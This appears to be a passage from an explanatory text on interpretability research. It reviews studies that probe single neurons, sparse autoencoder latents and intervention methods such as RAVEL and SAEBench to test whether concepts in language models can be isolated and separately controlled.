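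### Probing with a few neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for these patterns in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, each limited to k neurons, to detect more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French or a word is a verb. They chose the neurons by training a probe on a large group, keeping those with the largest weights, and repeating this as they lowered k from 256 to 1. For small k, they could also use an algorithm guaranteed to find the best group. With k = 1, the method closely resembles SNC, except that several features may share a neuron.

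"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports what may be the first example of neurons in superposition in a full language model, found in its early layers. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security", but also to many unrelated phrases. None of them separated "social security" from everything else, but the sum of their activities did so almost perfectly.

The experiment also shows how a high single-neuron score can mislead. For each of 21 compound terms, probing identified many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the term from phrases that shared one of its words. In a much larger collection of text, the same neurons also responded to many other kinds of phrases. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but less than half of the cases that activated it were titles, and the rest were section headings. The tester therefore has to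 check both how well a neuron separates the test examples and what else activates it.

Middle layers had neurons that seemed to be dedicated to one property of the text, such as being in French or in the programming language Go. Gurnee and colleagues set the French neuron to 0 in the running model and measured the model's *loss*, its average error in predicting the next piece of text. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the loss on French text rose by 8%. In the largest, with about 524,000, deleting one neuron raised it by only 0.2%. A neuron can thus be an excellent detector of French while the model barely depends on it. (Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, so the experiment can't establish how the trend continues.)

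On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but this varied by feature. Some features gained a dedicated neuron, while others split into more specific features. For example, a large model might have separate neurons for capitals in abbreviations, programming constants and shouting, but none for capitals in general. Its SNC score for "all capitals" would then be lower than a smaller model's, even though it distinguishes more uses of capitals.

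A feature that needs several neurons may also be a combination of simpler features. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for whether a person is alive, for gender and for particular sports. A probe for "living female soccer player" would need three neurons, even if each neuron is perfectly aligned with its own factor. Sparse probes can also miss redundant copies of a feature. Finding these copies requires removing the chosen neurons and searching again, as in latent decimation.

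### Neurons against combinations of neurons

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, compared neurons with other directions by changing what a model does. Their test asks whether one can change a single attribute of something the model knows about, such as a city's continent, and leave its other attributes alone. For one example, the steps are:

1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the value of the feature that supposedly holds the continent.
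2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but replace that feature with the value from Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia".
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

The score is the average of how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. The inserted value comes from a real input, which avoids much of the problem of choosing an artificial value. The table gives scores in per cent for the 32-layer model Llama2-7B, on cities and other entities that weren't used to find the feature, and on new sentences.

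| Method | What it replaces | New entities | New sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | All the neurons | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| DBM | A chosen set of neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | The same, trained to spare other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Learned combinations of neurons | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | The same, trained to spare other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned sparse features | 48.6 | 46.8 |

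Combinations outperformed sets of neurons by 4 to 12 points under the same kind of training. This is evidence that the attributes lie along directions that don't match the axes. But the "neurons" here are coordinates of the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Gurnee and colleagues explain that nothing in the design of the residual stream favours its axes. They probed neurons inside the layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and makes alignment more likely. RAVEL's result doesn't rule out aligned neurons inside the layers.

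No method separated all the attributes. Changing a city's country tended to change its language too, and latitude and longitude were hard to separate. All five methods trained with labels had trouble with the same pairs, so the difficulty probably comes from the model rather than from any one method.

### New coordinates from sparse autoencoders

If concepts don't line up with neurons, one can look for coordinates that they do line up with and apply the tests there. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to find them without labels. It converts a list of neuron values x into a longer list h, most of whose entries are 0, and then rebuilds x:

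h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of h. The entries of h are called latents or features, and ideally each one represents a single concept. In the example with ten neurons and 120 features, a perfect SAE would have 120 latents, and every feature would score 1 for single-unit detection.

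In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and evaluated them in eight ways, one similar to SNC and two similar to NK. In the test similar to SNC, they picked the latent whose average activity differed most between texts with and without a concept, and trained a linear probe on that latent alone. In the two tests similar to NK, they set a group of latents to 0. For the first, they started with a classifier that had learned to use gender as a clue to a person's profession, and checked whether removing the gender latents made it better at recognising the profession. For the second, they removed the latents for one class and checked whether only the probe for that class got worse.

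Unlike NK, these removal tests remove at least five latents at a time (20 in the main results), so a concept can score well without having a latent of its own. They also keep the original probe instead of training a new one, as NK does. A large drop shows that the probe relied on the removed latents, but another probe might still find the concept elsewhere.

Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested sets of latents that must each rebuild the input, did best on single-latent probing and on both removal tests, although they were slightly worse at reconstruction. Their advantage grew with the number of latents. So the usual training goal, accurate reconstruction with few active latents, doesn't reliably lead to separate concepts. Karvonen and colleagues add that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks. (The benchmarks have since come under scrutiny themselves, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder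 Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).)

The sparsity penalty can also damage alignment directly. Suppose one latent represents "starts with S" and another represents a particular word that starts with S. Both should be active whenever that word appears, but the penalty is lower if only the second is active and it also represents the first letter. The general latent might then respond to 95% of words starting with S and miss the rest for no visible reason. This effect is known as *feature absorption*. On a balanced test, the general latent would still have an SNC of about 0.95, so the score alone would hardly reveal the gap. Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption separately.

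Results for latents may not apply to the original network, because an SAE rebuilds the neuron values only approximately. After a knockout, a concept could vanish from the latents but remain in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this reconstruction error in image models by splitting the neurons themselves. It collects the inputs that activate a neuron most, groups them by which neurons in the previous layer caused the activation, and divides the incoming weights among new subunits. A neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans would become three subunits, whose values always add up to the original neuron's value. The paper reports that the subunits are at least competitive with SAE latents at representing single concepts.

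### Can separated features be controlled separately?

*From Isolation to Entanglement*, a study from December 2025, tested whether features that look separate can also be changed separately. Most of its SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe needed about ten features to get close to its full accuracy, so SNC would be well below the accuracy of the full probe.

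The study tested Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on artificial sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", it selected the feature with the greatest estimated influence on that value and set that feature to five times its highest normal activity. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how much each concept had changed. *Selectivity* is the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in all the values of the other concepts.

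| SAE type | Mean selectivity, Pythia-70M | Mean selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 | 0.30 |

(These figures are for SAEs trained on text in which two of the concepts had a correlation of 0.1. With a correlation of 0.9, most were similar.)

A selectivity of 0.30 means that the unintended changes add up to more than three times the intended one. But that sum covers seven to nine other values, so the average unintended change is a little under half the size of the intended one, which is still far from independent control. The best individual features had much higher selectivities, from 0.74 to 1.21.

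Yet in the study, changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1.00), so the features hardly interfered with one another. Suppose one feature strengthens positive sentiment by 2 units and past tense by 1, and another strengthens past tense by 3. Changing both would strengthen past tense by 4. The combined effect is predictable, but using the first feature to change sentiment still changes tense too.

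Some of the side effects may come from the size of the intervention, because five times the highest normal activity is well outside the model's usual range. Replacing a feature with its value from another sentence, as in RAVEL, would test this. According to the study, the features that best detect a concept in the input also may not be those that control it in the output. A high SNC can identify a good detector, but finding out whether changing the detector would change only that concept requires a test in the running model.
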